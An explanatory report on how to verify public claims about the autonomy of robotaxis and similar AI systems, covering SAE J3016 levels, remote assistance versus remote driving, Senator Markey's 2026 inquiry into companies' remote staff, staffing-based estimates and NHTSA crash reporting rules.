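# Verifying public claims about how autonomous a deployed AI system is

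## What a claim of autonomy asserts

An autonomy claim is a public statement that a system does a stated task without human control or help. Companies make such claims about robotaxis, robots, shopping apps and AI agents (software that uses an AI model and tools to take a series of actions toward a goal). The public mostly sees the result, such as a car arriving or an order going through, which looks the same whether the system worked alone or a remote employee supervised, advised or steered it, or finished the job. Verifying the claim requires finding out what people did, how often, and what would have happened without them.

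Robotaxis have the most developed vocabulary for this. Take a single trip: a passenger orders a car through an app, it pulls up with nobody in the driver's seat, and it carries her four miles across town. People may still be in any of these places:

- The front passenger seat, where a safety monitor watches the system and can intervene, perhaps with a stop button. A safety driver does the same job from behind the wheel, and the empty seat rules out only the safety driver.
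- A following car, whose occupants watch the robotaxi and can reach it quickly.
- A remote desk, possibly hundreds of miles away, where someone sees the camera feeds and answers the system's questions, or takes over the steering and brakes.
- A mapping team, which surveyed the streets beforehand and marks changes to them.
- A depot, where staff checked the car and put it into service that morning.
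- A recovery crew, which drives out to fetch the car if it gets stuck.

*Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, lists six roles that people play in operating these systems (operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer), each with an on-site and a remote version. Some of the people involved have no bearing on who is driving, such as mappers, who work before the trip, and recovery crews, who start after the driving has stopped. Most of the argument over autonomy is about the people who work remotely.

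### Three questions behind the SAE levels

Most companies and regulators borrow their terms from SAE International, an engineering society. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, has six levels of driving automation, distinguished by three questions.

Whether a vehicle is autonomous depends partly on who does the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. Choosing a destination is not part of this task, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving.

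Part of a claim of autonomy is who or what provides the fallback when something breaks or the car leaves the conditions it can handle. Either a person takes over or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that can be on the shoulder of the road or in the lane the car was already in.

A claim of autonomy applies within a particular operational design domain (ODD), the set of places, speeds, weather and times of day for which the manufacturer designed the system. One part of the ODD is the geofence, a mapped boundary outside which the system will not operate.

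| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding to the road | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Human and system, one each | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when alerted | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

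Under J3016, a Level 2 system is driver assistance, so a human must supervise it at all times, however rarely she has to act. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which do the whole driving task while they are on. A Level 3 system can still alert a person to take over, but it has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert while that person gets ready. At Level 4, nobody has to respond. A system that can stop itself safely in only some of the situations that require it remains at Level 3.

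The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, published in September 2026, has plainer short descriptions. It now describes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions, but the words "to mitigate risk" are useful because they allow for a Level 4 car that needs a human driver for some other reason, such as getting home after a breakdown.

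SAE says its level numbers are not a ranking, although they look like one. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is harder to build. A claim of "Level 4" therefore conveys very little unless it also states the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate.

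### The manufacturer assigns the level

Under section 8.2 of the 2021 edition of SAE J3016, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on its design intent for the production version, without having to pass a test. A prototype whose maker intends it for Level 4 is therefore already Level 4, even if a test driver has to keep intervening. US federal policy once took a similar approach. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that in 2016 the Department of Transportation left manufacturers to determine their own levels, and that the road safety regulator, NHTSA, would tell them if it disagreed.

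Koopman has criticized this rule for years. A 2021 post, *Automation Levels for Vehicle Testing*, since marked obsolete, makes the objection most bluntly, noting that the Level 4 label can apply both to a true self-driving car with no human supervision and to an early prototype that can barely stay on the road without a driver's help.

The rule can also make the level a company claims look too low. Tesla sold a feature named "Full Self-Driving" and described it to California's Department of Motor Vehicles as Level 2 (Stanford CIS, 2021). Koopman (2021) called section 8.2 the technical crux of the dispute over the feature's level. If Tesla intended the feature to run one day without a human driver for safety, it was a Level 4 feature under test by SAE's rule, regardless of what the driver had to do in the meantime. Widen and Koopman (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full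 Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argued that the beta release qualified as Level 3 or 4. The classification mattered legally because California's testing rules depend on it.

Koopman's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) starts with the role of the person in the car and sorts vehicles into four modes by who is responsible for driving and for safety. The modes, as listed in autoevolution's *AV Safety Expert Proposes a New Classification for Autonomy Levels*, are driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing. A separate category for testing fixes the worst of the problem, because an unreliable prototype no longer shares a name with the finished product.

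SAE's rule is sensible for a vocabulary. No complete set of tests exists that could conclusively establish a feature's level. A level is also meant to tell users which jobs are theirs and which are the system's, and that division should not change each time something goes wrong. A Level 5 feature that meets one road it cannot handle is still Level 5, and a person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 system is still responsible for the fallback. But the rule also means that "our system is Level 4" is, strictly speaking, a report of what the company is trying to build.

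Evidence from the road can still count against such a claim. In section 8.1, SAE International gives the example of a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, and classifies it as Level 3, not Level 4. A staffing plan or a log of the same rescue every week might be evidence of that reliance, but one odd incident will not be enough.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

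The 2021 revision of J3016 added remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives when the system meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The system does all the driving in both of SAE's examples. In one, a car cannot get past unexpected roadworks, and a remote person supplies a new path around them. In the other, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the remote person sees from the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

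In remote driving, often called teleoperation, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, or performs the fallback, and has authority to overrule the system. SAE does not count remote driving as driving automation.

So a Level 4 car can use remote assistance and stay at Level 4. The level depends on who does the driving task and the fallback, and advice transfers neither. A practical way to see this is to imagine that the connection to the remote desk goes dead. The car at the roadworks stays where it is, or pulls over. The passenger is late and annoyed, but nobody had to rescue her from a moving vehicle. (A stationary car is not always harmless. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, points out that dozens or hundreds of robotaxis waiting for help could block emergency responders.)

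Dependence on remote driving is much harder to place, because the same control desk can fit several levels:

- A delivery vehicle on a closed campus breaks down, parks itself, and a remote driver then brings it back to the yard. This is SAE's own example, and the vehicle is Level 4, because the system had already handled the fallback.
- An empty car alerts a remote person, who has to take over within seconds. That is Level 3, with nobody on board.
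- A remote person watches the road continuously and brakes when the system errs. Those are the roles of Level 2. If the manufacturer is testing a system that it intends to run without the watcher, section 8.2 makes it Level 4 anyway.
- A car stops safely by itself at every awkward junction, and a remote driver takes it across. The system performs each fallback, which suggests Level 4, yet it plainly cannot drive the whole route. The company can reply that those junctions lie outside the ODD, and the manufacturer is the one who defines the ODD.

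Yoshida notes in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* that J3016 has no separate term for a remote monitor or remote supervisor, although monitoring the road is a core part of the driving task.

Even advice from a remote assistant can become part of driving. On January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, a robotaxi passed a stopped school bus that had its red lights and stop signs on. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) attributes the incident to an exchange in which a remote assistant had to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. A preliminary federal investigation report, cited in Koopman's *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, describes a remote operator's mistake as a contributing factor. SAE's definition of the dynamic driving task includes recognizing and classifying objects, but SAE also treats identifying an empty bag, which is classification,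 as assistance. The two definitions overlap here, and nothing in J3016 quite resolves the overlap.

Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* summarizes the industry's position, with a little simplification, as being that a remote operator without a steering wheel is not driving, so the computer is driving and is responsible for safety. That is a poor test, because SAE defines remote driving by what the person does in real time, not by the equipment they use. Koopman goes a long way in the other direction in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, where he suggests that a car from Waymo, the US robotaxi company, arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help, then returns to Level 4. J3016 does allow a vehicle to change levels mid-trip, but a Level 2 driver supervises everything, and a person who answers one question about one bus does not.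 Whether Koopman's description fits depends on whether the car is moving while it waits, whether the assistant is also watching the traffic, and whether the system can reject a bad answer.

### Autonowashing and the reverse error

Critics usually complain that autonomy claims exaggerate. Liza Dixon (2020), in *Autonowashing*, named the practice by analogy with greenwashing. The word was already in use, and *Alex Roy's Glossary of BS in Mobility, Self-Driving and Autonomy*, from the winter of 2019/2020, credits Dixon with it. She defines autonowashing as making unverified or misleading claims that misrepresent how much human supervision a partly autonomous product needs. It "makes something appear to be more autonomous than it really is". O'Toole (2021), in *Word*, reproduced her definition for the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Dixon also applies the term to fully autonomous systems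 whose makers exaggerate what the systems can reliably do.

The definition covers unverified claims as well as misleading ones, so a company can be at fault for asserting something that nobody has checked. It doesn't require intent, so a journalist who repeats a wrong description in good faith is also autonowashing. The definition is less helpful about advice because it concerns supervision. A robotaxi that calls a remote desk for advice on every trip may need no supervision in Dixon's sense but still need a good deal of human labour.

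The reverse error is to treat any human help as proof that the automation is fake. People who think of autonomy as all or nothing can easily make this error. Roy thinks of it that way, but his test excludes only a vehicle that "requires any human supervision." If "supervision" is stretched to mean "help", even a car that needs remote help with an empty bag once a week counts as remote-controlled. The newsletter Changing Lanes counters this error by comparing Waymo's remote staff to air traffic control, since they help the system through ambiguous situations without steering. The Office of Senator Markey, which is not an industry advocate, likewise describes remote assistants as people who generally do not control steering, braking or acceleration.

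A robotaxi's remote advisers are comparable to air traffic controllers, whose mistakes can also kill people. The school bus incident shows that an adviser can determine what the car does next, even though the car is not entirely under remote control. Koopman uses the phrase "remote drivers" for all robotaxis, which blurs the distinction between advising a car and driving it. Investigators need that distinction, but Koopman is still right that the safety of the service depends on the car and its remote staff together.

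### A template for a checkable claim

"Autonomous" is too loose a word to test. SAE avoids it in J3016, partly because it hides the question of whether a vehicle depends on outside entities for important functions. A claim becomes checkable once it has six entries:

1. System and version. Companies change the software by update, so last year's record may describe a different driver.
2. Task, with a start and an end. "Drives from pickup to drop-off" covers more than "drives on the freeway".
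3. Conditions: the ODD, including the geofence, hours and weather.
4. Permitted human input: who may act on the system, from where, and whether they may advise, supervise or drive.
5. Rate of that input, with its denominator (per mile, trip, hour or task).
6. Who handles failure, and what happens if that person does not answer.

An SAE level together with an ODD fills in the third and sixth entries and part of the fourth, but it doesn't include the rate. A car that requests advice once a month and a car that requests it on every block can both be Level 4, though the businesses are very different and the machines probably are too. The choice of denominator can also mislead. If a fleet needs one piece of advice per 100 miles and its trips are five miles long, roughly one trip in twenty needs advice, which sounds rare. But if the fleet has 1,000 cars that each cover 200 miles a day, staff must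 handle 2,000 requests a day.

Stanford CIS judged Waymo's use of "fully driverless" questionable but far more defensible than Tesla's "full self-driving". The template is useful here because how defensible the phrase is depends on which of three claims Waymo is making.

| Entry | Nobody in the driver's seat | No human driver anywhere | No human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Named car and software release | Same | Same |
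| Task | Pickup to drop-off | Same | Same |
| Conditions | Stated geofence, hours and weather | Same | Same |
| Permitted human input | Anything from outside that seat, including remote driving | Remote advice only | None after the passenger sets the destination |
| Rate of input | Could be continuous | Remote driving zero; advice at a stated rate | Zero |
| Who handles failure | Possibly a remote driver | The system stops safely; people may then recover the car | The system stops safely and gets going again unaided |

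SAE's formal term "driverless operation" is close to the first column. It means that nobody on board is a driver or is standing by to take over, though a remote person may be standing by. An ordinary reader probably hears the second claim or the third. The word "fully" adds to the confusion, because SAE reserves "full" driving automation for Level 5 and considers it incorrect to call a geofenced Level 4 vehicle fully automated. If a company leaves the conditions entry blank, readers may assume the claim applies everywhere.

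The three claims also need different evidence. A bystander with a phone can check the first for any given car. One answered request for advice refutes the third. The second requires records of what remote staff sent to the car, and even records that show no remote driving only put an upper limit on how often it happens. If 3,000 logged trips contain no remote driving, the true rate is probably below one trip in 1,000. This limit has 95% confidence and comes from the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trips. It holds only if the trips are representative and independent, and if the company logged everything.

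## What companies disclose about their remote staff

Companies have records of what their remote staff do but publish little of them. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies for details. His inquiry is the closest thing to a survey of the industry's remote operations.

### The Markey inquiry

On February 3, Markey (2026) sent the same 14 questions to Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Among other things, he asked how often vehicles request help, what share of those sessions change the vehicle's plan, whether remote staff may drive, where they work, how long messages take to reach them, and which crashes they contributed to. All seven replied between February 17 and March 26. Markey's staff sent follow-up questions and published the results on March 31 in *Remote Back Seat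 Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

The inquiry relies on what companies report about themselves. Markey's letters were requests, not subpoenas, and his office does not describe inspecting any control room or log. A company takes some risk by giving a senator a false figure, so the specific statements deserve weight. Several companies left questions unanswered, which is much less risky.

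No company disclosed how often its remote staff help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility and Waymo called the figure confidential. Tesla did not answer the question and cited trade secrets at the end of its letter. Nuro and Zoox wrote general letters that gave no rate.

Motional came closest to giving a number. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, and that share is now about 6%. Motional presents this as progress, and it may well be, but it did not disclose the total number of interactions. The share would have fallen by the same amount if the number of requests about obstacles had stayed the same while total requests grew fifteenfold.

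The companies disclosed more about where their remote staff work and what those staff are allowed to do. The table combines information from the companies' letters and their answers to the follow-up questions.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay, in milliseconds | The most that remote staff may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | Give information or advice |
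| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140; worst case 500 | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | Approve or suggest a path, or direct the car to a safe stop |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | Give "limited, structured input" |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Drive the car at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Suggest a path; in reserve, move a stopped car at 2 mph |
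| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 | Suggest a path |

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, and no other company in the inquiry has assistants overseas. The assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine driver's licences, and Waymo says it trains them on the road rules where its cars drive. Markey's office considers the use of overseas assistants a safety risk because road rules differ between countries. The assistants' location doesn't affect how autonomous the cars are, since an assistant gives the same amount of help from the Philippines as from Michigan.

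Markey asked how long a vehicle waits before a person starts to deal with its request, and how long the vehicle then takes to act on the answer. Most of the figures companies gave him are transmission times. A difference of a tenth of a second in transmission hardly matters when a car has stopped to wait for advice. Waymo reports transmission time separately from the whole exchange, which it says averages "a matter of seconds", including the person's thinking.

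Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established an equivalent limit for remote assistance. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that says its staff may drive remotely, and it gave no figure for its delay.

### What remote staff may do

Six of the companies say that their staff only advise. In a typical session described by Motional, a car meets unfamiliar traffic controls near a pickup point, stops, and sends the remote centre a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and proceeds only if it judges the manoeuvre safe.

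May Mobility's remote agents suggest or approve driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The vehicle can still reject or delay the suggestion, but in these cases the agent is authorizing an exception to its normal limits, which is a bigger responsibility than identifying an object on a camera feed.

The companies also differ in how they describe what remote staff do between requests. Waymo says its agents do not passively watch any vehicle, and that each waits in a pool, answers a request from one car, and returns to the pool. Zoox says its remote staff monitor the fleet, but also that they are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. Nuro refers to remote assistants "who supervise vehicles", though elsewhere in the same letter it describes them as giving limited input. These differences may only reflect loose wording. But the need for continuous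 supervision distinguishes driver assistance from automated driving, so an investigator would want to know what the assistants' screens show when no car has requested help.

Tesla's letter describes the most authority for remote staff. They can advise the car, change its path, reboot its systems, and move it a short distance forward or backward. As a last resort, they can take direct control. Tesla says they can do this only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its automated driving system grants access, and that the system then limits them to 10 mph. Elsewhere, the letter gives a stricter condition, that direct control can begin only when the car is stationary. Tesla says the purpose is to move a car out of a bad spot without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

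This arrangement can be consistent with Level 4 if the car has already brought itself to a safe stop, as in SAE's example of the broken-down delivery vehicle, but it contradicts a claim that no human ever drives. How far Tesla's service falls short of that claim depends on how often the last resort is used, which Tesla describes only as "rare". Tesla also did not answer Markey's question about crashes in which remote staff played a part, so federal crash reports are a better source on those.

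Waymo says it has never used remote driving and that nobody can start driving one of its cars remotely. It also describes a tool that comes close to remote driving, with which a specially trained agent in the United States could prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. The tool is for cars that have stopped beside the shoulder of a high-speed road and are still partly in the lane. In its letter of February 17, Waymo says nobody had ever used this function outside training.

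The person using Waymo's tool would decide when the car moves, and the car would follow a fixed steering angle instead of planning a path. That resembles Tesla's nudge, which Tesla lists separately from direct control. Either could count as remote driving under SAE's definition, depending on who controls the motion and watches for obstacles while the car creeps forward. Neither company explains who does this. For Waymo, the question is mostly theoretical as long as the tool stays unused.

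Markey's office reports that every company gave an assurance that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Most of the letters contain a version of this assurance. Tesla gave a looser one, describing limits on speed, acceleration and connection quality within which the car accepts commands. As a counterexample, the office cites the Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant's error. This single case shows that the car's own check can fail, but not how often.

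### The arguments for keeping the rate private

Companies most often cite trade secrecy as their reason for not disclosing how often remote staff help their systems. Waymo says that disclosing this rate would reveal its engineering progress and expansion plans to competitors. This is plausible because remote help costs money, so anyone who knew how much of it Waymo's cars needed could estimate how cheaply the company can add more cars.

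But Waymo's own list of secrets is hard to accept as it stands, because it includes the ratio of operators to vehicles, which can be calculated from the same letter. The letter gives the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet, which work out to about 43 cars per agent. Both numbers also appear in Waymo's public blog post *Advice, not control* (2026). Secrecy better justifies withholding a breakdown by city and hour than withholding one annual average. Nuro adds that detailed answers could create security and privacy risks, but an average rate would not identify passengers or open a network connection.

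Waymo has also released a similar figure after first withholding it. At a California hearing in January 2026, it claimed confidentiality over how many of its cars had stalled during a power cut in San Francisco the month before. Three weeks later, it voluntarily disclosed 1,593 stoppages in a filing (Waymo, 2026), but reserved its right to keep such data confidential in future.

A company's wish for secrecy is an objection to publishing its records, but a regulator or an auditor can examine them privately. Waymo objected to putting the data in a letter that might become public without legal protection. Markey wants the public to see the rate, arguing that companies make bold public claims about their vehicles and should show how much people contribute. His argument is strongest against a company that advertises full autonomy, because that claim makes human help relevant.

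May Mobility argues that companies measure remote help differently, so their numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". Waymo says the raw number of requests for remote help is not material, because the car resolves the "vast majority" by itself before an agent answers. Some requests have nothing to do with driving, such as checking whether the cabin is clean.

In a footnote, Markey cites a 2021 Reuters report in which a former Waymo remote operator said he had to "disengage" the system about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. Markey calls the discrepancy unexplained. The operator and the company may have been counting different events under the same name.

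Markey had already partly addressed this by asking how often sessions occurred and in what proportion of them human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. With both numbers, readers would not mistake requests that the car resolved by itself for rescues. A company could publish its definitions with the numbers.

It is harder to establish whether the car needed the help. California's Public Utilities Commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo objects that only an expert review of each stop could show for certain that the assistance was necessary. That is fair, but Waymo also says it logs every interaction and audits the logs regularly, so experts could review a random sample of stops and publish the result with a margin of error.

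Another argument for withholding the rate is that the technology changes too fast. May Mobility says that its rate is "continually changing" and that past results do not predict future ones. Companies can address this by publishing the figure with a date and a software version, so it is a weak reason to withhold the figure, especially for companies that cite the improvement themselves. Waymo says that it has "materially reduced" requests per mile over time, but outsiders would need at least two of the numbers it keeps confidential to check that.

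The most serious objection is that a public league table of the rates would reward companies for making their cars ask for help less, when a car that asks whenever it is unsure may well be safer than one that guesses. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues that a few requests an hour look bad but are not about safety. Markey (2026), in his request that the road safety regulator investigate, partly agrees, saying that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

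So the rate of remote advice should not serve as a safety score. It is still evidence about autonomy, but a high rate would refute only a claim of "no human help", not a claim of "no human driver". Markey's office draws a broader conclusion, arguing that frequent help undermines the companies' claims of autonomy even when nobody is driving remotely.

When it released the report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing legislation that would include reporting requirements.

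### What happened when Cruise gave a number

In November 2023, after General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, had halted its driverless service, the New York Times, citing two people familiar with the operation, reported that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The newspaper also reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Nexa (2023), an Italian mailing list, reproduced the passage containing the staffing figure.

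Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, wrote on the forum Hacker News that remote staff assisted the company's cars 2 to 4% of the time on average in complex urban environments. He thought this was already low enough that reducing it much further would bring little benefit. According to Gizmodo, Cruise then told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles.

"Every few miles" and "2 to 4% of the time" can describe the same operation, even though the first makes the cars sound much more dependent on help. The Times counted how often help occurred, while Vogt measured the share of driving time it took up. If a car averages *v* miles per hour and has a help session every *d* miles, a session begins every 60*d*/*v* minutes. If sessions take up a fraction *f* of driving time, the average session lasts 60*fd*/*v* minutes. Neither source gives an average speed,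 so the table assumes 12 mph, which is reasonable for dense city traffic.

| Miles between sessions | Minutes between sessions | Session length at 2% of the time | Session length at 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 25 | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |

Sessions of 15 to 60 seconds are what one would expect if a person looks at a camera feed, works out what is in the road and clicks on an answer, so both accounts could be true.

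The Times and Cruise's CEO, Kyle Vogt, still disagree about what counts as "intervened". According to Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system*, Vogt said that the Times figure counted sessions the car had started, and that the car resolved many of them before a person looked. If so, people acted less often than once every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise did not say what proportion of sessions the car resolved this way, which is the second number that Markey asked for in 2026.

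The Times's figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle covered Cruise's whole operations staff, but the Nexa post took it to mean that the cars needed constant remote control. Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, as The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reported, so most of the operations staff must have been doing other work or were off shift.

In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus acknowledged that Cruise might just be very careful and that the interventions might be minor, though he doubted it. He wrote that nobody could judge without knowing what the remote staff were doing and why. He was right, because Cruise's percentage does not separate cases where a car only asked for confirmation from cases where, without remote help, it would have been stuck in the road until someone retrieved it.

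### A ceiling from staffing figures

Even if a company withholds its rate, its staffing limits how much help it can give. Suppose each remote agent deals with one car at a time. An agent has 60 minutes of attention to give in an hour, so the average vehicle can receive no more than

60 × agents on duty ÷ vehicles in service

minutes of human attention per hour. For Cruise, one assistant per 15 to 20 vehicles gives a ceiling of 3 to 4 minutes, or about 5 to 7% of the time. Vogt's 2 to 4% is below that, so his two figures are at least consistent with each other.

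Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. If all 3,000 were in service, agents could spend an average of at most 1.4 minutes per hour on each vehicle (60 × 70 ÷ 3,000), or about 2.3% of the time.

But some of those cars are always charging or parked, which leaves more attention for the rest. Dividing by Waymo's weekly miles and trips avoids this problem. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 705,600 minutes of attention a week. Waymo reported more than 4 million miles and about 400,000 trips a week, so the ceiling is roughly 11 seconds of attention per mile, or 106 seconds per trip. If we assume the cars average 15 mph, about 1,600 are driving at a typical moment, and the ceiling per vehicle-hour rises to about 2.6 minutes.

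Waymo has too few remote staff for a hidden person to supervise each car throughout its trip. That would take about 1,600 people at a typical moment, and Waymo has 70. Even with several camera feeds on a screen, each of the 70 would have to watch about 23 moving cars, and could not give each one the attention that a Level 2 driver must give to a single car.

The ceiling is weak evidence of how often Waymo's cars get help. Within the allowance of 106 seconds per trip, agents could give ten ten-second answers on every trip, or they could spend most of their shifts waiting. The ceiling also doesn't establish that Waymo's cars needed less help in 2026 than Cruise's did in 2023. At 12 mph, Cruise's 2 to 4% is 6 to 12 seconds per mile, and most of that range is below Waymo's ceiling of 11 seconds per mile.

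The calculation also depends on Waymo's own count of its staff and on whom that count includes. The 70 include the US team that deals with collisions, the police and towing, which leaves less time for advice on driving. If employees with other job titles also help the cars, the true ceiling is higher. The figures are also getting old, since Waymo served six cities in February and was deploying cars to 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

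An average can also hide the moments when help matters most. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some first asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. By about 5 p.m., requests were well above their usual volume, answers were slow, and some cars were waiting at intersections. In a filing, Waymo explains that cars in this situation wait until an agent has dealt with the request. In its letter to Markey less than three weeks later, Waymo emphasizes that cars ask for context even when they could confidently proceed. Both statements can be true of different requests, but during the blackout some cars did depend on an answer.

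Zoox describes a more direct link between staffing and service. It tracks how busy its remote staff are, and if they are overstretched, it can bring in more staff, move sessions to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill in Washington, DC, dated November 9, 2026, that would let the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles set ratios of remote operators to autonomous vehicles. If the department set a minimum, companies would have to employ enough people to meet it whether or not the cars needed them, so a ceiling calculated from staff numbers would be an even weaker guide to actual use.

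### The TÜV SÜD audit

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, an outside safety testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme and, separately, how it manages its safety case (its formal argument that the cars are safe enough to deploy). For the remote assistance audit, the auditors reviewed training and working practices and spent several days watching operations at a remote assistance site. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed industry best practice.

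In its letter to Markey, Waymo adds that the audit covered cybersecurity and evaluated whether the agents' activities met the definition of remote assistance as opposed to remote driving. The evaluation of the agents' activities is the most relevant part for an autonomy claim, because auditors who watch the agents work can see what their controls do instead of relying on Waymo's website, which says they only advise. A visit of several days provides good evidence about routine tools and tasks, but much weaker evidence about rare events, which may not happen while the auditors are there.

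The standard came from the industry. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a programme of SAE's affiliate for industry groups, published it in 2023, and Aurora says that it "led the charge" to create the definitions. Markey complains that the document offers limited information on how remote assistance works in practice and does not identify the safety risks it could create. An audit against this standard can show that Waymo follows the agreed procedures, but a company can follow them all and still need help on every trip. The audit also came before the school bus incident, which arose during a routine part of a remote assistant's work.

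Waymo's announcement gives TÜV SÜD's favourable conclusions and quotes one of its directors. It leaves out how many sessions the auditors examined, whether they found any shortcomings, and how often the cars sent requests for help.

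## What federal crash reports and inquiries reveal

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, can order companies to answer its questions, whereas Senator Markey could only ask them about their remote staff. A company that does not answer NHTSA fully and truthfully risks penalties of up to about $139 million. NHTSA has used this power to collect crash reports since 2021 and to question Tesla about its robotaxis since 2025. Its files show that people have driven Tesla's robotaxis remotely on public roads, but not how often.

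### Manufacturers certify their own vehicles

A manufacturer does not need federal approval for a new design before putting it on the road. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply. NHTSA investigates if a certified vehicle appears not to comply. The law forbids a company to issue a certificate if it has reason to know the certificate is materially false or misleading (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*).

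The certificate does not cover autonomy. Manufacturers assign their own SAE levels, and no federal body approves a level before the car goes into service. NHTSA treats driving automation as vehicle equipment, so it can act if the system has a safety defect. But a car that a remote employee drives competently all day may have no safety defect, even if its maker advertises it as fully autonomous.

### What companies must report

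NHTSA's main source of evidence is the Standing General Order (SGO), which requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Private owners do not have to report. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies if the automation was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, and it requires more of companies with automated driving systems (ADS) than of those with Level 2 driver assistance.

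| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report on this ground |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report on this ground |
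| Smaller damage, if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report on this ground |

The deadlines run from the day the company has notice of the crash, which can come from a lawsuit or an unverified news story. Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and file again after ten days. NHTSA dropped both requirements, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

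Because the duties differ, a company has to tell NHTSA whether its system is an ADS or driver assistance. This is a firmer commitment than an advertising claim, because a false report can lead to penalties. But the category partly reflects intent, since NHTSA follows SAE in counting a prototype as an ADS if its maker intends it to become one, even with a safety driver aboard. Companies have also misclassified their systems, reporting an ADS as driver assistance or the reverse, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

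To establish who was driving, a reader has to combine several fields of the crash report. One field records the most advanced automation engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, so a company must still report a crash if its automated driving system (ADS) switched off a second before impact. But a system recorded as engaged may not have been driving at impact. If a remote driver takes over and hits a fence 20 seconds later, the company can correctly report that the ADS was engaged. Read literally, the rule might also exempt a crash that follows a full minute of remote driving with the ADS off throughout.

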